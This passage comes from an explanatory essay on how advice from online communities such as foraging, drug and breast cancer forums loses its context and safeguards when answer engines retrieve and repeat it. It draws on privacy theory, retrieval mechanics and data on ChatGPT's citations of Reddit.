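Drug forums usually have no form to fill in, but people who ask for advice there often volunteer the details. For *Decoding the Narratives*, Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) collected 267,748 posts from four Reddit drug forums and labelled 500 by hand. About two-thirds of the labelled posts were mainly requests for advice or information. Around half covered ways of taking a drug and around half covered its effects, with some overlap, while 16% covered safety and 2% overdose. In one post they reproduce, the writer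 gives their age, the drug, how long ago they took it, and their symptoms since.

Someone answering that post knows that the writer has already taken the drug, so a reassuring reply doesn't encourage the writer to take it. There is less evidence about the replies themselves. Bouzoubaa and colleagues cite a study by Wombacher and colleagues (2020) of r/Drugs, a large Reddit forum, which found that most of the support members gave each other was practical and aimed at safer use. This is good evidence that members are trying to reduce harm, but it doesn't show how often their advice is right.

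### Rules, reputations and jokes

Poisons Help limits who can answer as well as how people ask. Only the group's administrators may identify anything, and nobody else may comment until they close the case. Woodfield told Science Friday that on Facebook "everyone has an opinion". Such opinions are a poor basis for deciding whether to take a child to hospital. Because ordinary members can't point out a mistake while a case is open, the group requires at least three of its identifiers to agree, so that if one makes an error, the others can correct it.

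Few forums control replies this strictly. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, collected rules from the 100,000 most popular Reddit communities. The rules varied considerably, and moderators did not enforce most of them. The researchers also gathered about 20,000 conversations in which a moderator had removed a comment and named the rule it broke. They sorted the violations into nine types, such as incivility, spam, wrong format and straying off topic. None of the nine types is false or dangerous advice, though a rule against low-quality posts might catch some of it. Moderators of a health forum may well differ, but across Reddit as a whole, moderators seem mostly to keep discussions civil and relevant, so spotting bad advice falls largely to other members.

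Members of a specialised community judge a reply partly by who wrote it. Woodfield looks for identifiers who have a record of being right and admit when they don't know. According to Griswold, many of the administrators taught themselves and many others have advanced degrees, but all have demonstrated their skill. Regulars in an ordinary foraging group remember roughly who has been right, and they give more weight to a "probably" from someone who has been right for years than to a newcomer's certainty.

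Regulars also know when someone is joking. Patrick Bjork, one of the Poisons Help volunteers, is well known in the group for "prescribing" ice cream after a child has eaten something harmless, and perhaps a glass of wine for the parents. Unlike the glue comment, this joke contains usable advice, which is that the mushroom isn't toxic and everyone can stay at home. But a stranger who doesn't know the custom could mistake the ice cream for a treatment.

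Drug forums can also contain both jokes and instructions. Bouzoubaa and colleagues report that Costello and colleagues (2017) sorted posts from r/opiates and r/trees, a cannabis forum, into categories that included instruction and banter.

### How often members corrected a mistake

The best-known measurement of correction comes from a breast cancer mailing list. Every message went to all of its roughly 500 subscribers, who were patients, relatives, friends and a few health professionals. Lynch (2006) wrote in *Some background on the list* that the list's only control was a daily limit on the number of messages, and that members met in person once a year. The list had no moderator, so members had to make any corrections themselves.

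*Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) examined all 4,600 messages posted to the list between 1 January and 23 April 2005. One doctor read them and picked out 32 statements that might be false or likely to mislead a reader without medical knowledge. Two other doctors, including a breast cancer surgeon, checked these against the medical literature, and the three agreed that ten were false or misleading (0.22% of the messages). Other members corrected seven of the ten, on average 4 hours and 33 minutes after the original message. The slowest took just over nine hours.

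Members could not have reliably identified these errors by the poster's reputation. Those who made the errors and those who corrected them were among the most active members in the list's history, and three of the six correctors had made errors themselves. Frequent posters have more chances to be wrong, so this doesn't mean they were careless. But it suggests that the list depended on members checking each other, whatever their standing. Outside sources may have helped them. *How Cancer Survivors Provide Support on Cancer-Related Internet Mailing Lists* found that survivors on similar lists sent each other links to definitions, treatment descriptions and research, sometimes from government agencies.

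The error rate of 0.22% probably underestimates how often members gave bad advice. The doctors did not count questions or anything phrased as an opinion, so they would not have counted "I believe this is safe to take" as an error even if it was dangerous. Only one of them read every message, and he may have missed some errors. Ten errors are also too few to show reliably how often members correct them. If the ten were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. One person supplied three of the seven corrections, all on whether drugs expire. Most of the errors were unlikely to hurt anyone, so they are weak evidence of how the list would have handled a dangerous one.

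Results from other communities vary widely. Esquivel and colleagues mention a study of an epilepsy forum in which about 6% of posts were inaccurate, more than 20 times the rate in their own study, though the definitions differed. On a mailing list about painful hands and arms, members rarely questioned each other's conclusions. In a letter titled *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, the consultant endocrinologist Dhatariya (2006) objected that breast cancer is common and gets a great deal of attention, while ignorance about rarer conditions remains vast. The objection is serious for specialised forums, since many exist because their subject is rare, and few people could recognise an error.

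The data are also over twenty years old. *The Past and Present of Breast Cancer Resources* rated 63% of breast cancer websites completely accurate in 2011 but 28% in 2019. The decline may not extend to discussion lists, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2005 figures still hold.

### What happens after someone objects

In a newer study, *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined what follows an objection, whether or not the objection is right. They compared Reddit with Moltbook, a forum whose participants are AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model to act with some independence. They matched five Moltbook communities with Reddit forums on philosophy, passing thoughts, surprising facts, science and building computers. The Moltbook posts date from January and February 2026, and the Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021, before language models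 could have written many of them.

The researchers searched for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong" to find replies that challenged an earlier comment. They then checked whether anyone answered the challenge, whether the challenged author came back, and whether that author attempted a *repair* (a clarification, apology, correction or evidence).

| Average of the five pairs, except the last row | Reddit | Moltbook |
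|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that get any reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Exchange continues for several turns | 38.5% | 0.09% |
| Author returns and makes a substantive repair | 34.4% | 0.40% |

The last row comes from a separate analysis in which the language model GPT-5.4 judged the repairs. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was much stricter about what counted as a repair on Reddit but still found a large gap. The phrase search was also less accurate on Moltbook, where only 22% of the challenges it flagged were real, versus 66% on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the difference in replies from about 33-fold to about 11-fold.

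Moltbook was only weeks old, but the gap remained when the researchers used only the first six months of each Reddit forum. The gap also seems to depend less on what the models can write than on what they can see on the platform. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 used the language of repair 40.9% of the time when it could see the challenge and 7.8% of the time when it could not. The rate was 7.3% when an ordinary comment of the same length replaced the challenge, so the disagreement itself made the difference. An agent can't respond to an objection it never sees, and FungiFriend's private answers put the foragers in its group in a similar position.

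The Reddit column is less reassuring than the contrast suggests. About four in ten challenges got no reply, which leaves a novice unable to tell whether the claim or the objection is right. People also came back partly because they were already having a conversation. A challenge raised the chance that the author would return by only 6.1 percentage points compared with other replies at a similar depth in the same thread. A return may not improve the advice either, since an author can concede to a challenger who is wrong. The breast cancer study is a better guide to whether the advice improved because doctors checked the facts. It also counted corrections from any member, which are enough to protect readers even if the person who made the mistake never comes back.

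### Communities that are not safe

A community can have all these safeguards and still be wrong, in which case they suppress good advice. A forum that encourages eating disorders can have entry requirements, strict moderators, respected regulars and quick replies to anyone who steps out of line. Its members may "correct" someone who wants to recover by telling them they are weak. Milder versions of this occur in communities that mostly help their members, as when stigma leads people in an opioid forum to dismiss a treatment that works.

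Correction can also come too late. Four and a half hours is quick for a mistake about whether old pills still work, but far too slow for someone who is already cooking the mushroom. Poisons Help needs to be faster, and Woodfield says it always answers within five minutes. In one early case, a hospital in Pakistan contacted the group about three boys who had eaten the same berry. Two were already dead. None of the volunteers knew the local plants, so Woodfield searched the web for "Pakistan red berry" and found a match after about six pages of results. The volunteers normally avoid searching on a hunch, and the group had no local expert to confirm or dispute the match. About a year later, the group learned that the third boy had lived.

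It is hard to know how often such groups get things wrong. The North American Mycological Association records poisonings, but Beug (2021) says in *2018 2020 Summary of Mushroom Poisoning Reports* that reports to it have dropped significantly because of new privacy laws. Beug adds that many people now go to a Facebook mushroom group when there is a poisoning. Woodfield's volunteers like to hear what happened to a patient but don't press anyone to tell them. Someone who misidentifies a mushroom might never learn that a hospital later corrected the mistake.

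Forums have always had readers who did not take part in the discussion. On the breast cancer list, about 310 people posted in a typical month, so roughly 190 of the 500 subscribers posted nothing, and anyone could read the public archive. Nobody could check whether these silent readers understood, but they got the whole exchange, as do people who find old threads through search engines. The correction was in the same inbox as the error, or a few messages away in the archive.

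The claim that advice is "safe inside" a community applies to a particular piece of advice and a particular set of readers, and a forum's existence doesn't prove it. The claim is strongest where somebody has checked what the reader knows, as AndroidAPS does, or where several competent people must agree before anyone answers, as in Poisons Help. It is weaker on an open forum where the only safeguard is that somebody might object. An uncorrected post there may be right, or nobody knowledgeable may have read it. In the breast cancer list's archive, the three uncorrected errors looked just like the thousands of accurate messages around them.

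## Two theories of lost context, applied to advice

Two ideas from research on social media and privacy, both older than answer engines, help to explain what happens to the forager's reply. *Context collapse* is the merging of audiences that were once separate, so that words meant for one audience reach all of them. *Contextual integrity* is the theory that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Context collapse helps to explain why the forager could leave so much unsaid, but contextual integrity is more useful for working out what an answer engine changes, although its author designed it to protect privacy.

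### The reader a writer has in mind

People speak differently at a job interview and at dinner with a partner because they know who is listening. Online they often don't know, so they write for an *imagined audience*, which may differ greatly from the people who read the post. Marwick and boyd (2010) studied this on Twitter in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* and observed that people may know a post could reach almost anyone and still write as if for a limited group.

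Context collapse happens when a site puts someone's friends, relatives, colleagues and employer into a single audience. The problem is older than social media. Marwick and boyd retell media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz's example of Stokely Carmichael, an American Black Power activist who spoke in different styles to black and white audiences. On television he had to use one style for everybody, and the one he chose engaged black viewers but alienated white ones.

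Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users about the readers they imagined. They questioned their own followers, people whose posts appeared in the public timeline, and accounts with large followings, and received 226 responses from 181 people. The sample was not representative, so the study shows some of the ways people think about their readers but not how common each is. Some pictured an ideal reader much like themselves, such as "a fellow nerd". Others worried about what Marwick and boyd call the "nightmare reader", the parent, partner or boss whom a post would upset most. Many censored themselves, avoiding subjects such as relationships or complaints about work. People who wanted a large following mixed posts for different groups with a few harmless personal ones.

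The forager who writes "that one is fine, cook it well" probably also has an ideal reader in mind, someone who understands that the answer applies to one mushroom. An answer engine repeats the advice to people the forager never imagined, and context collapse describes that part of the transfer well.

Twitter users' ways of coping would work badly here. A forager writing for the nightmare reader, perhaps a hungry beginner in another country, would have to repeat the basics in every reply or stop replying. Either would make the forum less useful to its members. The forager also couldn't predict which replies an answer engine would use.

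Context collapse also concerns a different kind of harm. Marwick and boyd studied self-presentation, which is how speakers manage the impression they make. On Twitter, the speaker usually suffers when the wrong person reads a post, and one respondent described being threatened with a lawsuit and loss of work over a tweet. When an answer engine repeats the forager's advice, the reader is the one who might be poisoned, and the forager may never hear of it. Marwick and boyd say that social media users worry far more about a parent or employer reading their posts than about a complete stranger. With advice, strangers are in the most danger, but speakers have little reason of their own to think about them.

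Context collapse explains how advice reaches unintended readers, but not how its wording changes. On Twitter, those readers usually see what the speaker wrote and can reply to it. Marwick and boyd did notice that people often altered messages when reposting them, sometimes losing the original author's name, but an answer engine rewrites its material routinely.

### Rules about where information may go

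The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, such as street cameras and records of what shoppers buy. Earlier theories of privacy had trouble with these cases, partly because the people being watched were already in plain view. Nissenbaum argued that every setting, including public ones, has norms about information.

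She distinguished two kinds of norms. *Norms of appropriateness* govern what people may reveal in a particular setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. *Norms of distribution* govern who may pass the information to whom. A doctor who tells a patient's employer about the patient's condition breaks a norm of distribution, even though the patient was right to tell the doctor. Breaking either kind of norm violates contextual integrity.

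Later versions of the theory are more detailed. According to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, a complete norm specifies five parameters:

- the *sender* of the information
- the *recipient*
- the *subject*, who is the person the information is about
- the *type of information*
- the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information may be passed on, such as "in confidence", with the subject's consent, or because the law requires it

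An analyst needs all five parameters because changing any one of them can make a proper flow of information improper. A street camera, for example, changes the transmission principle, though people sometimes defend it by saying that any passer-by could see the same things. Pedestrians can look back at a passer-by but can't see who is watching through a camera, so the watching is no longer reciprocal. Nissenbaum also cites two large studies in which she and Kirsten Martin asked people to judge descriptions of how information was used. All five parameters affected the participants' judgments, and different people could interpret the same description differently if it left some out.

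A new practice can break a norm and still be justified. Nissenbaum initially presumes that established norms are right, then considers who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their details will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care. That purpose can also favour sharing, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials against a patient's wishes.

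### The forager's reply in five parts

The theory concerns personal information, so applied strictly, it gives little reason to object to the answer engine's reply about the mushroom. The thread contains some personal information, such as where and when the member went foraging, but the reply leaves that out. Using the theory to judge whether advice is safe therefore extends it beyond personal information.

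*Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (O'Neill, 2022) already extends the theory to the full range of human concerns and values. In O'Neill's procedure, an evaluator first considers whether a technology is likely to disrupt an established norm, and then whether that norm serves ends that people share. A foraging forum's rule about photographs fits this procedure well, because it serves the shared end of avoiding poisoning.

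Since the forager's advice is about a mushroom and not a person, "subject" in the table below means whatever the advice is about.

| Parameter | In the forum | In the answer engine's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A forager whom the regulars know | A company's system, which mentions only "experienced foragers" |
| Recipient | The member who posted the photographs, with other members reading | Anyone who asks |
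| Subject | The mushroom in the photographs | A species and, in practice, whatever the reader has picked |
| Type of information | The result of an identification, with a cooking instruction | A general statement about what is edible |
| Transmission principle | Only after the member has shown the mushroom and said where it grew, and in public, where others can object | On request and in private, with no mushroom shown |

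All five parameters change. The change of subject is the one that could poison somebody, because the reader may have picked a different mushroom. The changes of recipient and transmission principle make anyone less likely to notice the mistake. If the engine quoted the forager word for word, the type of information might stay the same, but the subject would still change when the reader applied the words to another mushroom.

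Someone who follows an ordinary search result to the old thread is also a new recipient, but the sender, subject and type of information stay the same.

### What needs replacing

Transmission principles are the part of the theory that applies most easily to advice. Many of a community's safeguards are conditions on who may give advice or what must happen before someone receives it, such as the rules of Poisons Help and the AndroidAPS exam. When an answer engine repeats the advice without these conditions, an analyst can name exactly which ones it left out.

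Consent is the most familiar transmission principle in privacy, but it does little to make advice safe. Personal information is often about the person its spread could harm, so it makes sense to ask for that person's permission. The risk from advice falls on the recipient, so a reader holding a poisonous lookalike would be no safer even if the forager had gladly let an AI company use the reply.

Advice also seems to need a sixth parameter for what the recipient does with the information. Nissenbaum says that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add such a *use* parameter and that she is increasingly persuaded. She has in mind companies that acquire data by taking over the firm that holds it. The case is even stronger for advice, because "edible when well cooked" is harmless to a curious reader but could kill a forager who relies on it to prepare a meal.

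A larger difficulty is that a well-established norm can still give bad results. Nissenbaum starts from what is appropriate, not from what is correct, because she presumes that established norms reflect a settled compromise between interests. That is a sensible way to decide who may know a person's salary, but whether a mushroom is poisonous doesn't depend on any norm. An answer engine could ignore the foraging forum's rules and still give safer advice than the forum, if it named the deadly lookalike and explained how to rule it out. An AI system ought to break the norms of a forum that encourages eating disorders. With advice, a broken norm is a good reason to look for a lost safeguard, but the analyst still has to consider what the safeguard was for and whether anything has replaced it.

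The five parameters also work best when information reaches its recipient largely unchanged. Nissenbaum treats inference as a separate and harder problem, and illustrates it with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest reveals that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest mentions having been the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who hears both can work it out, and the norms for each remark may not cover that conclusion. An answer engine can similarly combine posts into a statement that appears in none of them, and it is unclear which forum's norms should then apply.

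### Why public posting does not settle the matter

An answer engine can change who is likely to receive the forager's advice, so it is not enough to defend it by saying that the post was public and anybody was free to read and repeat it. Nissenbaum discusses a similar argument about court records, "public is public". People could already read the paper records at the courthouse, but comparing the five parameters before and after the records go online shows that, among other changes, different people are now likely to receive them. Similarly, letting other shoppers see what is in one's trolley is different from letting a data broker collect the information.

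Zimmer (2018) recommends contextual integrity to researchers who collect people's online data, partly because the theory does not rely on a simple division of information into public and private. Answer engines also collect public posts for purposes the writers may not have considered.

Whether the forager has a right to object is also separate from whether the reader is safe. The reader's safety depends on the rest of the thread, which was also public but which the answer engine omits.

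Anyone who gives advice on an open forum knows that silent readers may see it, and a considerate forager might add a few words for them. It is much less reasonable to expect the forager to write every reply so that it makes sense to someone who can't see the thread.

### Whose norms, and which setting?

Contextual integrity has become so popular among privacy scholars that few of them criticise it. The legal scholar Diamantis criticises it in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), which considers what would happen if judges applied the theory. A judge would have to decide what kind of setting a dispute belonged to, and then weigh values such as freedom, efficiency and security with no ranking to follow.

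The theory's defenders have compared Google's search engine to a public library, where a reader's borrowing history is confidential. Diamantis points out that the local library required a driving licence to issue a card, so the same comparison might also justify Google demanding identification before every search. When so much is open to argument, the side with the better lawyers will tend to win. Companies could also change their practices so gradually that people got used to each step, and each new practice would become the norm for judging the next.

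Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, argues that the library comparison contradicts the theory. Under the theory, norms get their authority from the setting in which they developed, so a library's norms have no special authority over the web. An evaluator could just as well compare the web to magazines or television news, and would then arrive at a norm of open access instead of confidentiality.

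Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, objects to O'Neill's extension on the grounds that social media don't clearly belong to any one setting. People are therefore confused about which norms apply, and studying the existing norms may not resolve this. Answer engines raise the same problem because they resemble, in some ways, several sources of advice with different standards. A field guide can make general statements about a species, though a good one also describes the lookalikes. Members of a foraging forum would want to see photographs before saying anything. A knowledgeable friend would remember that the person asking had never picked a mushroom before.

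Prégent objects that an analyst who picks a convenient older practice for comparison may see no broken norm, and so never reach the moral part of the assessment. Nissenbaum's best reply is that the analyst doesn't need a comparison, and can set out the five parameters of the new flow and go straight to interests, values and purposes. Prégent's objection is much weaker if that is right, although people would still disagree about values. Despite the criticism, Diamantis allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available.

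This reply works better for physical danger than for privacy. People who disagree about what an answer engine resembles can still agree that its advice shouldn't poison readers. Gradual changes in norms also threaten the analysis less. If everyone came to accept eating mushrooms on a chatbot's word, the practice would no longer break a norm, but the poisonous species would still be dangerous. To measure the harm, someone would still have to count the poisonings and find out what the patients had read, which rarely happens now. Harm reduction remains a hard case because people disagree about whether the main purpose is to prevent deaths among drug users or to reduce drug use.

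### The same ideas in work on AI

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) extends contextual integrity from particular flows of information to communication as a whole. It defines context as the "who, why, where, when, and how" of an exchange, as distinct from its content. People have *contextual confidence* when they can identify the true context of a message and protect their own messages from reuse and recombination outside the intended context. Violations of contextual integrity should be rare where contextual confidence is high.

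The paper places AI in a long line of technologies that made context harder to recognise. Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds* sounded like news bulletins, and some listeners believed that Martians had invaded. Broadcasters afterwards took more care to say when a programme was fiction. A forum joke repeated in an AI Overview causes similar confusion, but there is no broadcaster who knows it is a joke.

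Jain and colleagues also use the idea from information theory that a message can be shorter if the receiver can use context to decode it. The forager's seven-word reply is an example.

The two parts of contextual confidence protect different people. If an answer engine linked prominently to the thread, the reader could identify the context, but the forager would have no more control over the reply. Letting the forager forbid reuse would protect the reply, but the reader might then get worse advice elsewhere. Identifying the context therefore matters more for the reader's safety. It may not be enough, since a beginner who learns that advice came from a foraging forum still doesn't know what its members take for granted. The paper proposes many measures but doesn't test them. Much of it is about deception, such as scammers imitating a relative's voice, whereas advice taken out of context can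 do harm even when everyone involved is honest.

Pragmatics is the study of how meaning depends on the situation in which people communicate. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) explains why giving a model more text may not solve the problem. Gvoždiak points out that engineers use "context" for the text a model can process at once or the text it learned from, while philosophers use it for the time and place of an utterance or the assumptions that the participants share. Developers have greatly increased the first kind of context without closing the gap in the second. Models also write for extremely varied audiences and can take on almost any speaker's role, which Gvoždiak treats as a new form of context collapse. Gvoždiak calls this combination *context frustration*.

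Gvoždiak's distinction fits the forager's case well. An answer engine could process every thread ever written about a species and still be unable to identify what is in the reader's basket. The paper goes further and argues that people and models can't, even in principle, arrive at shared assumptions the way two people usually do. This is a philosophical argument with no experiment behind it, and safe advice may not require that many shared assumptions. In Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, people need only understand each other well enough for their present purpose. The volunteers in Poisons Help share few assumptions with a frightened stranger on another continent, but some clear photographs and a place name are often enough.

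*Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about mixed-up contexts from interviews with 15 professionals who use AI at work. They were chosen from 235 respondents in the United States and Canada for their range of jobs and frequent use of AI. One of the two problems the study identified is *context rot*, which occurs when stored information stops being relevant but the system continues to use it. For example, a biologist had told ChatGPT that a technique suited an experiment, and it kept recommending that technique when the biologist later asked for new ideas. FungiFriend's advice about the arsenic-accumulating mushroom may have become outdated in a similar way.

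Moss and colleagues use "context collapse" to mean that information from separate situations runs together, whereas Marwick and boyd used it to describe audiences. A research analyst looking for doctors who had worked in Canadian nuclear medicine got many physicists, apparently because they also had the title "doctor". A radiologist with a middle-aged male patient received suggestions suited to children. Preventing such mistakes fell mostly to users, who kept separate conversations for separate projects or used different tools.

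The study had only 15 participants, most of whom described past experiences, so it can't show how often these problems occur. It is also unclear from the radiologist's account whether the first question gave the patient's age and sex. If it didn't, the system may have lacked information. The radiologist could recognise a children's diagnosis, redirect the system and check its next suggestions in a source he trusted. A beginner with an unfamiliar mushroom might be unable to tell that the answer was about a different one.

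## How forum posts are selected and weighed

When a beginner asks an answer engine about a mushroom, the engine's retrieval system first selects a few passages from an enormous number. If those passages don't include a post's votes, its date or another forager's objection, the model can't take that information into account.

Companies reveal little about how their AI systems select and weigh forum posts. Outsiders have recorded some of the searches that ChatGPT runs, but much of the rest is inference from how developers usually build such systems.

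### From a thread to passages

The system first needs a copy of the thread. The company that runs it can use a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, to copy what a visitor would see, or it can license the posts. OpenAI and Reddit announced in May 2024 that OpenAI would receive structured posts from Reddit in real time. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* points out that the public still doesn't know how OpenAI divides this material between training, retrieval and other uses. A structured record can include the forum's name, the date, the votes and the comment that a reply answers, so this step could preserve nearly everything. The forum's rules are most likely to be lost, because they are usually on a separate page.

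Next, the system usually cuts long pages into passages. In the forager's thread, one passage might contain the opening post, another the reply "that one is fine, cook it well", and a third an objection about the gills posted an hour later. A system that stores only text also loses the photographs. Developers can label each passage with the thread's title, forum and date, but outsiders can't see whether ChatGPT or AI Overviews use such labels.

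A smaller model called an encoder then turns each passage into a *vector*, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system does the same with the question and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

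An invented example using vectors with two entries shows why the cutting matters. Suppose the first entry measures how much a text concerns a certain species, and the second how much it concerns eating. The beginner's question about whether the species is edible has the vector (4, 3). The forager's reply never names the species, so its vector is (0, 5) and its similarity to the question is 15/25, or 0.6. If the system adds the thread's title, which does name the species, the vector might become (3, 4) and the similarity 24/25, or 0.96. Adding the title makes it easy to find a reply that might otherwise never have reached the beginner, and "that one" now seems to mean the whole species.

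Similarity scores mostly reflect a passage's topic. "Safe to eat" and "not safe to eat" can have very similar vectors, so a high score doesn't show that a passage is right, or even which of the two claims it makes. Votes and the poster's record don't count unless developers add them separately.

### One question, several searches

ChatGPT often turns one question into several searches, which marketers call fan-out queries. For the beginner's mushroom, it might search separately for the species, its lookalikes and ways to cook it. The search for lookalikes may turn up the warning that the forager left out.

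The analytics firm Promptwatch tracks these searches by sending ChatGPT large numbers of prompts. According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*, on 8 August 2026 the average number of searches per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83, and the share of searches limited to a single website rose from 0.37% to 16.8%. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, links the change to a GPT-5.6 update that OpenAI had announced two days earlier. OpenAI hides the instructions it gives the model, but Willison's tests suggest that the search tool accepts a query, a limit on the age of results and a choice of websites.

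When an AI system limits a search to one website, it chooses the source before it has any results. If ChatGPT searches only a health department's site, no forum thread can appear, however good it is. The limit can also favour a forum. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) records a search limited to a single Reddit forum and the previous 3,650 days. The search used the forum's name, but there is no sign that it also retrieved the forum's rules. A ten-year limit also excludes little outdated advice. It would have narrowly excluded the glue comment, which was 11 years old, but it would allow an eight-year-old post calling a mushroom edible, even if foragers have since stopped eating it.

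The system then ranks what it has found. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* describes an analysis by Ahrefs, a search analytics company, of 1.4 million prompts to GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Ahrefs found that ChatGPT was more likely to cite pages whose titles and addresses closely matched its narrower searches. Ahrefs estimated the matches with open-source tools, so the finding is a correlation and doesn't show how ChatGPT ranks pages. A Reddit thread's address normally includes the forum's name and words from the title, which may help the thread rank well. But a close match doesn't show whether members rejected the advice in the thread. Votes may also affect the ranking, but the glue comment reached an AI Overview with only eight upvotes.

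Finally, the system selects what the model will read. Ahrefs found that ChatGPT cited about half of the pages it retrieved, but only 1.93% of those from a dedicated Reddit source, separate from its general web search. Ahrefs concluded that ChatGPT uses Reddit to learn about topics and gauge consensus without crediting it. That may be right, but the system could also have discarded the threads before the model wrote its answer. *ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT fetched 221 pages to answer a question about customer support software, including 84 from Reddit, and cited none of the 84.

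| Step | What can survive | What easily goes missing | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Forum name, votes, date, replies | Rules | The companies announced the licence, but not how OpenAI uses the posts |
| Splitting | Forum name and date, as labels | Replies in other passages, photographs | Inference from usual practice |
| Vectors | The subject | Votes, date, the poster's record | Inference from usual practice |
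| Several searches | Forum name as an address, date as a limit | Rules | Recorded searches |
| Ranking | Forum name and title, perhaps votes and date | Signs that members disagreed | Correlations in citation data |
| Final choice | Any labels still attached to a passage | Replies that the system did not choose | Recorded citations, with the model's reading inferred |

### How much forums feed the answers

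Analytics firms usually measure a site's influence by its share of citations, and Reddit's share in ChatGPT has changed abruptly several times. Klonick and DiResta report that it dropped from roughly 10% to around 2% in September 2025, before the fall in August 2026. One explanation for the 2025 drop is that Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once that month. Reddit threads often appear far down Google's results, so a company that bought those results from an outside provider would have received fewer of them. The analytics firm Semrush doubted that this could explain the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI may also have deliberately changed its mix of sources.

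The share later recovered. It quadrupled between March and May 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Profound published by Foundation, a marketing company. Over roughly the same period, the proportion of ChatGPT's searches containing the word "reddit" rose from almost nothing to over 4%. ChatGPT may therefore have been searching specifically for Reddit content more often, instead of finding it in general results.

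| Date | Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | From roughly 10% to around 2% | Klonick and DiResta |
| Early January 2026 | About 4% | Foundation, from Profound |
| 11 March 2026 | 2.1% | Foundation, from Profound |
| Late May 2026 | 8.5% | Foundation, from Profound |
| 18 July to 7 August 2026 | 3.83% | Klonick and DiResta, from Promptwatch |
| 14 to 17 August 2026 | 0.52% | Klonick and DiResta, from Promptwatch |

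Each firm tracks its own set of prompts, so the table is better evidence of sudden changes than of Reddit's true share. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) gives Promptwatch's figure for September 2025 as 3.2%, far below the 10% reported before the share fell that month.

The drop in August 2026 had two stages. Reddit's share fell from just under 4% to about 2.5% on 8 August, when ChatGPT began limiting more of its searches to single sites, and then to below 1% six days later. The change in searches might explain the first stage, but no announced change explains the second, and Promptwatch can't rule out a fault in its own data collection. Axios reports that Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, over the same period, so most of the change was specific to ChatGPT.

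Major publishers are affected as well as forums. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% even though their Google rankings had stayed stable. In November, *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) reported a Semrush study in which Google's AI cited social media more often and ChatGPT cited it less, though Reddit still dominated ChatGPT's social media citations. *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Reddit has been losing visibility in ordinary Google results.

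Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) cites an Ahrefs finding that Reddit appeared in 5.5% of AI Overviews responses, more than any other source. Averages can hide heavy use of forums for particular questions. In the search that Mohanadasan recorded, 48 of the 71 results were Reddit threads, and six of the eight citations were to the forum that ChatGPT had named. Mohanadasan concludes that the August drop depended on the question rather than being a general shutdown. Specialised forums may be among the few sites that cover a rare illness or a local mushroom, so Reddit could supply much of the advice on such subjects even when its overall share is half a percent.

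Forum posts can also influence an answer through training. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* reports that, in an experiment with product recommendations, brands that ChatGPT included in its first search appeared in 68.9% of its final answers, compared with 2.1% for brands it found only through retrieval. The model seems to have started with brands it already knew and then searched for pages about them. Advice on mushrooms or medicines may work differently, but the result fits Agnoli and colleagues' suggestion that a model may write a health answer first and find matching pages afterwards.

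### When the sources disagree

The passages for the beginner's question may include one from a forager who calls the mushroom fine and one from a health department that warns against it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how a source's name affects which of two conflicting facts a model accepts. They used fictional people, buildings and other subjects so that no model could already know the answer. The two tables in each of their 7,440 pairs differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables in each pair to different invented sources, which could be government agencies, newspapers, named individuals or social media accounts.

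The model had to choose answer A or B. Its *source preference* was the change in the probability of A once the sources had names:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first table would not look like trust in its source.

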